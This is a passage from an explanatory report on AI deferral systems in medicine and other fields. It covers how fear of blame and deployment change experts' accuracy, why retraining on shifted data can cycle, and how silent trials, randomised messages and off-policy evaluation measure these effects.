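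The second radiologist missed the bleed twice but got less blame, perhaps because the first reading showed that they had formed their own opinion. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment, which suggests that reading the scan first removes most of the extra blame, though the participants and scenarios differed. Bernstein told the trade journal AJMC (2026) that two readings take practices longer but reduce their liability. The late alerts in German breast screening already come after the radiologist's own reading, which is the order jurors prefer.

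Mock jurors see a short summary and don't deliberate or hear expert witnesses, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The differences between conditions are more informative. The results also come only from lay people, whereas in some countries a doctor's opinion largely decides the case.

### When doctors judge other doctors

In German malpractice cases, courts appoint independent medical experts, and their view of whether the doctor acted reasonably often decides the case. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) put 248 German physicians in that role and asked members of the public in Germany and the United States to judge the same case. The scenario came from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested it on 2,000 American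 adults. An AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Who judged | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
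| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated the doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. That comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from normal practice. In the nonstandard cases, a doctor who rejected the AI gave the usual dose, yet was rated no higher than one who followed the AI. The AI's backing seems to have roughly offset the departure from normal practice, though the statistical test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

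Physicians were more forgiving than the public, but they lowered their ratings of a doctor who rejected standard advice by about as much as Americans did. This suggests that doctors also find a decision against the AI harder to defend, though the physicians came from four academic hospitals and were judging a fictional colleague.

### What doctors fear and what they do

Jurors' opinions matter for a deferral system only if doctors anticipate them and judge cases differently as a result. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

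*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Overall, 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis, but the share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys. It was 85% in a survey where 28% of respondents were familiar with AI, and 19% in a similar survey where 77% were. Familiarity may reduce the concern, but two surveys aren't enough to establish that.

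None of this shows that worried doctors recall more patients. Interviews give slightly more direct evidence of what doctors do. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed hospital staff in Glasgow before and after the introduction of software that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer. The radiologists became confident about disagreeing with the software, but worried that less experienced colleagues would not be. One described asking a colleague for a second opinion on young patients' scans only because the AI had flagged them, and added that without it "I would have called it normal and just carried on". This radiologist had a lower threshold for acting when the AI flagged a scan, but did not mention blame and may simply have found the flag informative.

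The breast-screening radiologists in Germany and Aberdeen overruled most of the AI's flags, which is evidence that they didn't strongly fear contradicting it. But the second look in Aberdeen found cancer in only 0.8% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. If most of the flags looked that weak, even a radiologist with a threshold of 4.8% would have dismissed them.

The rise in recalls in Córdoba is equally ambiguous, because it could have happened whether radiologists trusted the AI's marks on the images or feared leaving a mark unanswered. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing every radiologist the same marks but storing them in the patient's record for only half of the cases. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings with the images, so the experiment would test an existing practice.

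### Withholding advice to remove the blame

If contradicting the AI carries a personal cost, a designer can reduce that cost by having the AI give less advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work this out in a formal model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant or ordering a test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. A mistake costs an additional amount, Δ, if the decision-maker made it against the algorithm's recommendation. The threshold for choosing the safe action then depends on the advice:

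after "safe": C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss) + Δ(miss)]

after "risky": [C(false alarm) + Δ(false alarm)] / [C(false alarm) + Δ(false alarm) + C(miss)]

With costs of 1 and 10 and a Δ(miss) of 10, the threshold after "safe" is 1/21, the same as for the radiologist with a flag on file. If a false alarm against "risky" advice costs an extra 1, the threshold after "risky" rises from 9.1% to 2/12, or 17%. Both thresholds therefore move further towards the advice than its information justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that Δ could come from audits and public criticism, or from people feeling losses more strongly when they have departed from a default.

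They prove that a larger Δ makes people follow the advice more and makes their decisions worse on average. In some settings, people would decide better without advice. The harm tends to be greatest on difficult cases, where people are unsure of the answer and so fear making a mistake.

In the main example, the person and the algorithm each see one number between 0 and 1 as evidence, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The table gives the share of wrong decisions when misses and false alarms count equally. The algorithm labels a case "safe" when its number is in the upper half and "risky" otherwise. In the last row, it gives no label when its number is in the middle third.

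| What the algorithm may say | No extra cost | Misses against "safe" advice cost double | Person never goes against "safe" advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.1% |

Adding a "don't know" message helps everyone, because three possible messages can carry more information than two. It helps the most fearful person most, cutting their errors by 7.6 points instead of 4.2, because they can then use their own evidence freely on the cases where the algorithm is least certain. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that if people follow "safe" advice too readily, the algorithm should usually give it less often, withholding it even in some cases where the algorithm itself would choose the safe action.

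The benefit depends on people treating the AI's silence as neutral. If they take it to mean that the AI found nothing, as the clinicians who saw deferral messages may have done, it acts as a recommendation to do nothing and influences their threshold for acting. Silence might also make doctors feel more exposed to blame. None of the juror experiments included an AI that declined to answer, so they don't show whether a jury would blame a doctor more or less for a mistake on a deferred case.

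## When a reacting expert breaks a deferral policy

An expert can react to AI, out of fear of blame or for any other reason, without a single case going to the wrong place. The claim that the reaction breaks a deferral policy rests on four premises:

1. The policy sends a case to the expert when the expert's accuracy on such cases is at least as high as the AI's.
2. The designers measured the expert's accuracy on decisions made without AI.
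3. Deployment changes the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases.
4. The change is large enough to reverse the comparison for some of those cases.

If all four premises are true, the policy sends some cases to the worse judge. Premises 1 and 2 describe how most designers work, but not all. The fact-checkers also reacted to the AI, yet the forecasts were still accurate because the designers had measured the fact-checkers' accuracy with the AI's predictions on screen.

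Premise 3 can hold even if nobody tells the expert anything about the AI. When Pesenti and colleagues gave people an even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, participants classified 75% correctly. When nine in ten galaxies were of one type, they classified 65% or 66% correctly. If accuracy on each type had stayed the same, overall accuracy in the two lopsided mixes would have been about 73% and 77%, so the change in mix alone lowered it by roughly 8 to 11 points. The participants were paid members of the public, and an expert might adapt better. But deferral policies routinely change the mix of cases, and a loss that large would eliminate many experts' lead over the AI.

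### When only the forecast is wrong

In the invented office, the expert was more accurate than the AI by four points in group B and by fifteen in group C. Suppose that deployment lowers the expert's accuracy by two points in each group, to 78% and 83%. The team then scores 92.5% instead of the forecast 93.1%, but giving group B back to the AI would lower the score to 92.1%. In this example, the forecast is wrong without premise 4, but the routing is still the best available.

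Real cases don't fall into three groups, and the expert is always only slightly better than the AI on some deferred cases. Suppose that the expert's lead over the AI is spread evenly from 0 to 20 points across the 30% of cases the expert handles, and that deployment lowers the expert's performance by six points on all of them. The expert is now worse than the AI on 30% of the deferred cases, but only by three points on average. Misrouting therefore lowers the team's overall performance by about 0.3 points, while the forecast of that performance is 1.8 points too high. A small shift mostly misroutes cases where it hardly matters who decides. It can do more harm when the expert has a small lead on a large group of cases, such as group B.

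A penalty for each deferral protects against a drop in the expert's accuracy. An office that counts each deferral as a twentieth of an error defers only when the expert is at least five percentage points more accurate than the model, so the expert's accuracy can fall by up to five points without dropping below the model's.

Accuracy can also hide a reversal when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. After the deferral message, the clinicians' missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and their false positives fell from 28% to 21%. If half of the conditions were present, their overall error rate would stay at 33.5%. But if a miss counts three times as much as a false positive, their weighted error total rises from 72.5 to 79.5 per 100 conditions. An AI with a total of 75 would look worse than the clinicians in records from before the message, but would do better than they do after receiving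 it. Neither change in the clinicians' errors was statistically significant, so this is only an illustration.

### An expert who improves

The policy can also defer too little. Suppose the records show the expert at 74% on group B, two points below the AI, so the AI keeps it. Suppose also that the expert would concentrate harder on deferred cases and reach 80% on group B, while accuracy on group C stays at 85%. The team scores 92.3% when it could score 93.1%.

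This mistake is harder to notice than the opposite one. An office that learns the outcomes of deferred cases can count the errors of an expert who gets worse, but it has no record of how an expert would have got better with cases they never received. Mou and colleagues describe a similar problem in their method for tracking experts who tire and recover. The method gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from deferred cases, so "a system that rarely defers cannot notice when the expert recovers".

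### The office after deployment

Now suppose the original records were right that the unassisted expert's accuracy is 80% on group B and 85% on group C, but deployment lowers it to 74% and 83%. The team's accuracy is then 68.6 + 14.8 + 8.3 = 91.7%. This is still higher than the AI's 90.8% alone, so a manager who checks only whether deferral is better than full automation will find nothing wrong.

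The AI is right on 76% of the cases in group B and should now handle them, which raises the team's score to 92.1%. Rerouting therefore recovers 0.4 of the 1.4 points by which the forecast was too high, and no policy could have achieved the remaining 1.0 point.

To keep checking the expert on group B, the office mixes a few of these cases into the expert's ordinary work without marking them as deferred. The expert judges them as before and gets 80% right. Because this is higher than the model's 76%, the policy defers group B again once the office retrains it on these results. The expert's accuracy on the group then falls back to 74%, and after the next retraining the policy stops deferring it.

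The table lists every policy that leaves group A to the AI, which is always the right choice here. It assumes that the expert's accuracy on a group depends only on whether the office defers that group.

| Groups the expert gets | Expert on B | Expert on C | Team's score | Groups the expert gets after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% (audit) | 85% (audit) | 90.8% | B and C |
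| B | 74% | 85% (audit) | 90.4% | C |
| C | 80% (audit) | 83% | 92.1% | B and C |
| B and C | 74% | 83% | 91.7% | C |

Retraining always changes the policy, so the office never settles on one. It alternates between the policies in the last two rows, although deferring only group C is always best.

The audit is partly to blame. Unmarked cases show how the expert judges group B when the office does not defer it, but the decision depends on how the expert would judge group B if the office did. An office that kept 74% as the figure for deferred cases would stop at group C. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally only to gather feedback. This would also give 74% if an occasional deferral affects the expert the same way as a routine one.

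*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the training. The method forecasts a case's outcome under each action the system could take, including each message it could show the person. It needs past data on people's answers to each message, and it assumes that an answer depends on that message and not on how the system treats other cases. The galaxy experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption, because people's accuracy depended on the rest of the queue.

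### Stable and optimal policies

The office's trouble is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it was trained to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. In the theory, θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is fixed and does not depend on θ.

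For a deferral system, θ is the policy, and each data point contains the case, the true answer and the expert's answer. In the office, only the expert's answers change with θ, but in a hospital that treats patients after sepsis alerts, the true outcomes change too.

If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point Z, a stable model satisfies

θ(stable) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ(stable))

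An optimal model satisfies

θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ)

An office can test whether its policy is stable by checking whether another policy would have done better on the current data. To find the optimal policy, it has to evaluate each policy on the data that policy would produce. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds best to what the other is doing now, and an optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and allows for the other's reaction.

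The office's optimal policy is to defer only group C, but no policy is stable. With the expert who improves, two policies are stable. If the AI keeps group B, the expert scores 74% in audits and the AI continues to keep it. If the office defers group B, the expert reaches 80% and continues to receive it. Retraining keeps the office on whichever policy it started with, so an office that started with unassisted records stays on the worse one, at 92.3% instead of 93.1%.

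Those records predate the first model, so they don't belong to any D(θ). *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that performative prediction leaves out this starting point and so can't express the effect of first introducing a system. In the office, the expert alone scored 91.0%. Introducing the policy added 0.7 points, and successive retrainings then alternately added and removed 0.4 points.

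### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if three things hold. The data must shift only gradually as the settings change, by at most ε for each unit of change in θ. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ. And the loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, a property called strong convexity, so that each dataset has one clearly best model. Retraining then converges whenever

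ε < γ/β

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the gap at least a thousandfold. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

A yes-or-no deferral rule does not meet the condition on the loss. As the threshold moves past a case, the case's loss jumps from the AI's error to the expert's, so the loss is neither smooth nor curved. The data can also jump. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, just as the office alternates over group B.

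Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cut-off. In Wisconsin, for example, schools offer extra help to students who score below a cut-off, and students' chances of graduating jump at that score. Hullman (2021), in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, describes another cause. A small update can make a model more accurate but clash with what its users expect, and users may stop trusting it and decide everything themselves.

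The office example may exaggerate the problem because all of group B moves at once. A rule that acts on a finely graded score usually moves only a few cases when its threshold shifts slightly, so if the expert reacts to the size or mix of the queue, that reaction will also be gradual.

### Deferring a share of group B

Suppose the office can send the expert any share q of group B, chosen at random, and the expert's accuracy on group B falls in a straight line from 80% when q is 0 to 74% when q is 1. At q = 2/3, the expert and the AI are both right 76% of the time. This policy is stable because, judging by the data collected under it, neither raising nor lowering q would improve accuracy.

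Retraining the policy until the expert is only as accurate as the AI on group B also gains nothing. The team scores 92.1%, the same as if the AI kept all of group B. The best policy sends the expert one third of group B. The expert is then right on 78% of those cases, and the team scores 92.2%. A retrained policy sends more because it keeps sending cases as long as the expert has any lead, without accounting for how each extra case makes the expert less accurate on all the others.

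Full retraining doesn't even reach the stable share. If the expert did better than the model on the latest data, the best policy for those data is to defer all of group B, and if the expert did worse, it is to defer none. The loss is linear in q, and Perdomo and colleagues showed that with a loss like this, retraining can swing between extremes even when a stable point exists.

Making the policy less abrupt helps it settle. Suppose the office defers half of group B, plus an extra share s for each point by which the expert leads the AI. This is the same as adding a penalty that curves the loss, and a larger s means less curvature. If s is 10% and the office begins by deferring everything, the share goes to 30%, 72%, 47% and 62%, and settles at 56%. If s is 25%, the share alternates between 0% and 100% and never settles. The expert's lead falls by six points as q goes from 0 to 1, so εβ/γ is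 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 in the first case and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in the second. A yes-or-no rule behaves like an extremely large s, because the smallest lead switches the whole group.

Farina and Perdomo removed the conditions on the data by letting the designer switch at random among several models. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have done better on all the data the mixture produced. They proved that common training methods find such a mixture however people react, as long as the loss is convex. Their later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), greatly reduces the number of models the designer has to try out. This matters in a hospital or a bank, where data may be plentiful but each new model takes months to introduce.

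Random switching doesn't help the office with its yes-or-no policies, whose loss isn't convex. Suppose it defers group B in half the weeks. It then gets 75% of group B right, the average of the expert's 74% and the AI's 76%. On the same data, the AI is right on 76% and the expert on 77%, the average of 74% in deferral weeks and 80% in audits. Both fixed policies therefore look better than the mixture, and any other proportion of weeks also fails the test. The theorem applies if the office chooses the share q instead, but a stable result can still be poor, as the two-thirds policy shows.

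### Models that learn from the people they advise

Many offices never learn the true answers, so they train new models to copy their experts. If an earlier model advised those experts, it also influences the new one. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied this loop in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, using the example of a company that trains its models on doctors' diagnoses.

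Their model depends on a curve that relates an AI's quality to the quality of the answers people produce with its help. Suppose for simplicity that each new AI copies those answers perfectly. If people with a 70% AI reach 80%, the next AI starts at 80%. Each version is at least as good as the last as long as people improve on the AI they are given, and no better than the last if they do worse than it. Sühr and colleagues proved that the process converges in both cases.

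The curve can meet the line of equal human and AI performance at several points, so the first AI can determine which resting point the company reaches. The company can't tell whether its resting point is good or bad, because it measures its AI by agreement with its experts, and the two agree at every resting point.

To estimate such a curve, Sühr and colleagues ran an online experiment. 1,408 people in Britain completed it, and the analysis used data from 1,289 of them. Each participant solved ten packing puzzles, choosing from 18 items to get as much value as possible into a bag with a weight limit. The best solution to each puzzle is known, so each answer can be scored as a percentage of the maximum value. Some participants worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from one of six AIs that scored between 72% and 92%.

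People who saw suggestions from the 72% AI scored 89.4%, and those with the 92% AI scored 92.6%. Their gain over the AI shrank from more than 17 points to about half a point, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues estimate that accuracy would settle at around 92%. An AI that was 20 points better raised people's scores by only about three points, so one round of the loop would remove most of the difference between a good first AI and a bad one. The same kind of shrinkage makes retraining converge in the theory of Perdomo and colleagues.

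The resting point is unimpressive, since comparable participants scored 90.9% without AI. Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the AI's, even though the screen showed the value of both. The resting point would have been higher if they had always submitted the better one.

Sühr and colleagues didn't run the loop. They trained all six AIs on optimal solutions instead of people's answers, and none scored above 92%, so the exact point where the loop would settle is a guess extrapolated from the end of the curve. People might also find it harder to correct an AI that had learned their typical mistakes than one with the same score but different mistakes.

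The experiment also tested whether pay affected scores. Participants got no bonus, or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point they scored above 70%, and each group's average score was between 88.6% and 90%. But all of these participants worked without AI, so the result doesn't show whether pay changes how people use an AI's advice. It is also little evidence of how penalties such as lawsuits would affect people.

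### Learning from human answers and learning when to defer

In the loop that Sühr and colleagues studied, the next AI is trained to reproduce people's answers, so it learns their mistakes. A deferral system instead compares a person's answers with the truth, so a mistake makes it less likely to defer similar cases to that person.

When an AI copies people, worse answers produce a worse AI, which may lead to still worse answers, so quality drifts in one direction until it settles. In the office, by contrast, a worse expert gets fewer cases, recovers, and gets them back, which produces a cycle. If the expert instead improves with more cases, the office behaves more like the copying loop, because a better expert gets more cases and improves further. Quality can then settle at a high or low level.

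A deferral system can't use the expert's own answers as the truth. Every expert would then appear right every time, and the system would defer every case unless deferral carried a penalty.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes content moderation in which the AI chooses which posts people review and then trains on their verdicts. If the reviewers become less accurate, the AI learns from worse verdicts and also looks worse when the platform checks it against those verdicts.

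Suppose that group B consists of yes-or-no cases, that the office scores the AI against the expert's answers, and that the AI and the expert make mistakes independently. If the AI is right on 76% of cases and the expert on 80%, they agree on 65.6%. When deployment lowers the expert's accuracy to 74%, they agree on 62.5%. The AI would seem to the office to be about three percentage points less accurate, although only the expert had changed, and the office would probably defer more cases to the expert.

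## Collecting expert data that stay valid after deployment

The hypothetical office kept changing its policy because its audit cases did not show how the expert judges the cases that the office defers to the expert. Designers can collect five kinds of data about an expert, and some reflect the expert's reaction to the AI much more than others.

| Data | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
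| Unassisted decisions from before the AI | The expert's accuracy on every kind of case | Any reaction to the AI, and any change in the cases since |
| Decisions made while the AI runs silently | The AI and the unassisted expert on the same current cases | Any reaction to the AI |
| Decisions with the score or deferral message shown at random | How the score or message changes judgments of similar cases | Reactions to the queue that a full policy would create |
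| A small share of cases deferred at random after launch | The expert's accuracy, under working conditions, on cases the AI normally keeps | What would happen if the policy sent all such cases |
| Unmarked audit cases after launch | The expert's accuracy on cases that look like ordinary work | Any reaction to being told that the AI deferred |

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases while the people deciding them can't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. The model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the area was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

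For a deferral system, a silent run also shows which current cases the policy would defer and how well the expert does on them unaided. It can't show how experts would react to the AI, because they don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* lists hidden output as a safety benefit because it rules out automation bias during the evaluation. For the same reason, the evaluation could not measure how much automation bias the AI would cause in use. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, cited in *STEP* (2026), found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the curve. Far fewer checked the AI's output against clinical ground truth, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the AI.

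A silent run is more useful alongside a visible one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced a language model that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes during a visit. One group of clinicians saw the alerts. For the other group, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. This let Penda compare visits that set off an alert with visits that would have done so. Penda began with an induction period so clinicians could get used to the tool. During the rollout, staff discovered that slow computer systems were delaying the alerts for many clinicians. Testing before launch had not revealed this problem.

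### Randomising messages and cases

Designers can directly measure how experts' responses shift by showing a score or deferral message at random, as the wildlife, hospital and child-protection experiments did. Randomising by case lets each expert serve as their own comparison, but experts may apply what they learn from the scores to cases without scores, as the judge in Dane County could have. Randomising by expert avoids this but takes more cases.

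Random deferral can show whether the expert has become better than the AI on the cases the AI normally decides. For example, the office could send the expert one in fifty of these cases, chosen at random, with the usual message.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes a method that compares cases just above and just below the policy's cut-off, as the study of Virginia's sentencing score did, so it needs no random routing. The method assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on whether the system defers other cases. That assumption fails if the size or mix of the queue affects the expert's judgments.

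Unmarked audit cases work best alongside marked ones. If the expert's accuracy falls only on marked cases, the message is the likely cause. If it falls on both, the cause is more likely to be the queue, fatigue or lost skill.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the office marks half of its group B cases as deferred, leaves the other half unmarked, and wants to notice if marking lowers the expert's accuracy from 80% to 74%. The standard formula for the number of cases in each half is

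n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.74, n is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.192) ÷ 0.0036, or about 770 cases in each sample. The office has to find out the right answer for all 1,540 cases in the two samples.

The required sample size, n, is larger if the office randomises by expert, because one expert's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each expert judges 50 cases and the correlation between decisions by the same expert is only 0.02, n roughly doubles to 1,500. If the office is measuring missed disease, n counts only patients who have the disease. At six cancers per 1,000 women, detecting a fall from 80% to 74% in the share of cancers found would take about 128,000 women in each group, more than the whole MASAI trial enrolled.

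The formula also assumes that the office tests the results only once. An office that repeats the test every month will raise false alarms in far more than 5% of years. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, recommend borrowing control charts from industry, which raise an alarm when a running statistic crosses a limit set to allow for repeated checks. They add that checking subgroups separately can reveal problems that an average hides, but needs more data.

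Detecting the fall in the expert's accuracy is still easier than deciding whether the expert or the AI should judge group B. The AI is right on 76% of group B cases, and the expert's accuracy has fallen to 74%. Confirming that difference would take about 7,350 cases judged by both, if their errors are unrelated. The office may reasonably decide not to collect them, since sending group B to the wrong judge lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

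### Treating the message as part of the policy

Gao and colleagues let the system choose what to show the expert as well as whether to defer. For each case, it picks an action with three parts: r is 1 if the case goes to the expert, s is the signal the expert sees (such as the AI's score or a warning), and g is a rule for combining the two answers. The loss is

ℓ = (1 − r) · l(AI's answer, truth) + r · [l(g(AI's answer, expert's answer), truth) + c(x)]

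Here l measures the error in an answer and c(x) is the cost of asking the expert. The formula resembles the one by Mozannar and Sontag, but the expert's answer now depends on s. The method has five steps:

1. Collect past cases in which the system took every possible action at least some of the time, and record the action, the final answer and the truth.
2. Start with a forecast that gives every outcome of every action the same probability.
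3. Use fresh cases to check whether the forecast loss of each candidate policy matches its loss in the records. Past cases count for more if the policy would take their action more often than the old system did. If the old system showed a message in a tenth of cases and the policy would always show it, each of those cases counts ten times.
4. If the two losses differ too much for some policy, shift the forecast probabilities to narrow the gap and repeat step 3.
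5. In use, choose the action with the lowest forecast loss for each new case.

If no gap larger than ε remains, the resulting policy's loss is at most 2ε above that of the best policy in the comparison set. If the cost of expert time changes, only step 5 has to be repeated.

The guarantee depends on the first step, randomisation, which must give each action at least some minimum probability, γ, in every kind of case. The number of cases that guarantees a reliable check grows with 1/γ². If the old system showed a message in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the check could need 100 times as many cases. An office that has always sent hard cases to the expert with the same message has γ = 0, so the guarantee does not apply.

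The most realistic test used readings of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists, whom Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had randomly assigned to see different information. For each X-ray, the system could use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. Gao and colleagues scored each reading from 0 to 1 by how close its probability was to the reference diagnosis. On 65 held-out X-rays, choosing separately for each X-ray scored 0.795 for one finding and 0.768 for the other, compared with 0.771 and 0.743 for the best single option used on every X-ray. When each radiologist reading carried a penalty of 0.10, the system assigned every X-ray to the AI.

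This result doesn't show how much the method gained by modelling the radiologists' reactions, because the method wasn't compared with a deferral policy trained on unassisted readings. The other two experiments relied partly on simulated people. In one, on house prices, the method reduced the average error from 13.4% to 10.5%. Almost all of that gain remained when the method never asked anyone to revise an estimate, so the gain came mainly from choosing well among estimates that people and two AIs had already made.

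Whether the method would end the office's cycle depends on what the expert reacts to. If the deferral message itself lowers accuracy to 74%, showing it at random will reveal this, and the method will leave group B to the AI. But suppose accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 74% as the office defers more of the group. If the office deferred a tenth of the group while collecting data, it would record 79.4% accuracy. The method would then defer the whole group, and accuracy would drop to 74%. To measure this effect, the office would have to assign whole queues at random, for example by sending all of group B to some experts and none to others for a month.

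### Using the expert's recent record

Mou and colleagues let the deferral policy change while the expert works. At case number t, the system defers when

P(mₜ = y | x, Hₜ) ≥ the highest P(y = k | x) for any answer k

This is the usual rule, except that the expert's chance of being right, on the left, now also depends on the history Hₜ of the session so far. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next, estimates that chance. For each case, it receives the features of the image or text and a mark showing whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. The mark stays the same when the AI keeps a case.

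The training loss is Mozannar and Sontag's, summed over the session. If the expert's current chance of being right is α, the ideal "defer" output is α/(1 + α), and the ideal output for each answer k is P(y = k | x)/(1 + α). The denominators are equal, so the largest output shows whether the expert or the model is more likely to be right.

In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session, the method beat ordinary deferral by 0.9 to 3.3 points on small photographs and by 0.9 to 1.4 points on abusive tweets. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one setting and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the swings in the X-ray experts' accuracy to tell the methods apart. They also tested the method by replaying the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs without AI. The gains were 3.8,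 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the last could be due to chance.

The expert's recent record helped surprisingly little. On the photographs, withholding it worsened results by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned when in a session each expert tended to do badly. The record helped more, by up to 0.58 points, when the expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five cases. A longer change caused more difficulty. In one test, the session ran longer than those in training and the expert's accuracy stayed ten points below the expected level. The network then did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral for one of the three simulated experts, though it did better for the other two.

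In all these tests, the experts' accuracy depended on how far the session had gone, not on what the system deferred to them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also tests experts whose accuracy changes, in one case drifting between perfect and random, but it attributes such changes to workload, fatigue and shifting subject matter.

Nobody has tested how the method would work with the reacting expert. It would have one advantage over the office's audit, because its marks come only from deferred cases and so would reflect the 74% and not the 80%. But 50 marks from an expert who is right 74% of the time look much like 50 from one who is right 80% of the time. A network trained on tired experts might also treat a cluster of mistakes as fatigue, defer less for a while and then try again. The expert would recover in the meantime and get worse when the cases returned, so the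 office could end up repeating the same cycle faster. The network might also withhold group C, where the expert is still 13 points better than the AI, unless its training included experts who got worse on only one kind of case.

### Cost, ethics and missing answers

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation before randomised trials, which are more expensive. Off-policy evaluation uses decisions made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, as in the third step of the method by Gao and colleagues. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, prefer randomisation where it is ethical and affordable. Otherwise they suggest introducing the AI at different sites at different times, or comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off.

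Random deferral sends some cases to the judge that is probably worse. In the office, the AI is right on 98% of group A and the expert on 95%. If the office sends the expert one in fifty of its 7,000 monthly group A cases, it should expect about four extra errors a month. Four wrongly refused purchases may be acceptable, but four missed cancers probably aren't. A hospital could limit random deferral to cases where the AI and the expert seem about equally good, which are also the cases where it most needs the data. Or it could keep the AI's answer as final and only record the expert's. The expert might then try less hard if they knew their answer didn't count, and hiding this from them would raise an ethical problem.

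Randomly showing or hiding an honest message is easier to defend, at least while nobody knows whether the message helps. The Colorado trial did this with risk scores for children.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use a record of every right and wrong answer to monitor individual experts, and recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

The hardest problem is often finding out who was right, and the answer can come late. In breast screening, an expert's record would describe how they worked two or three years ago. In the photograph tests by Mou and colleagues, feedback that arrived only every ten cases lost more than half its value for the expert who benefited most from it, whereas feedback that was wrong 30% of the time lost about a quarter.

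The AI's output can also change the outcome itself, as sepsis alerts do. Feng and colleagues describe the same problem in models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital.

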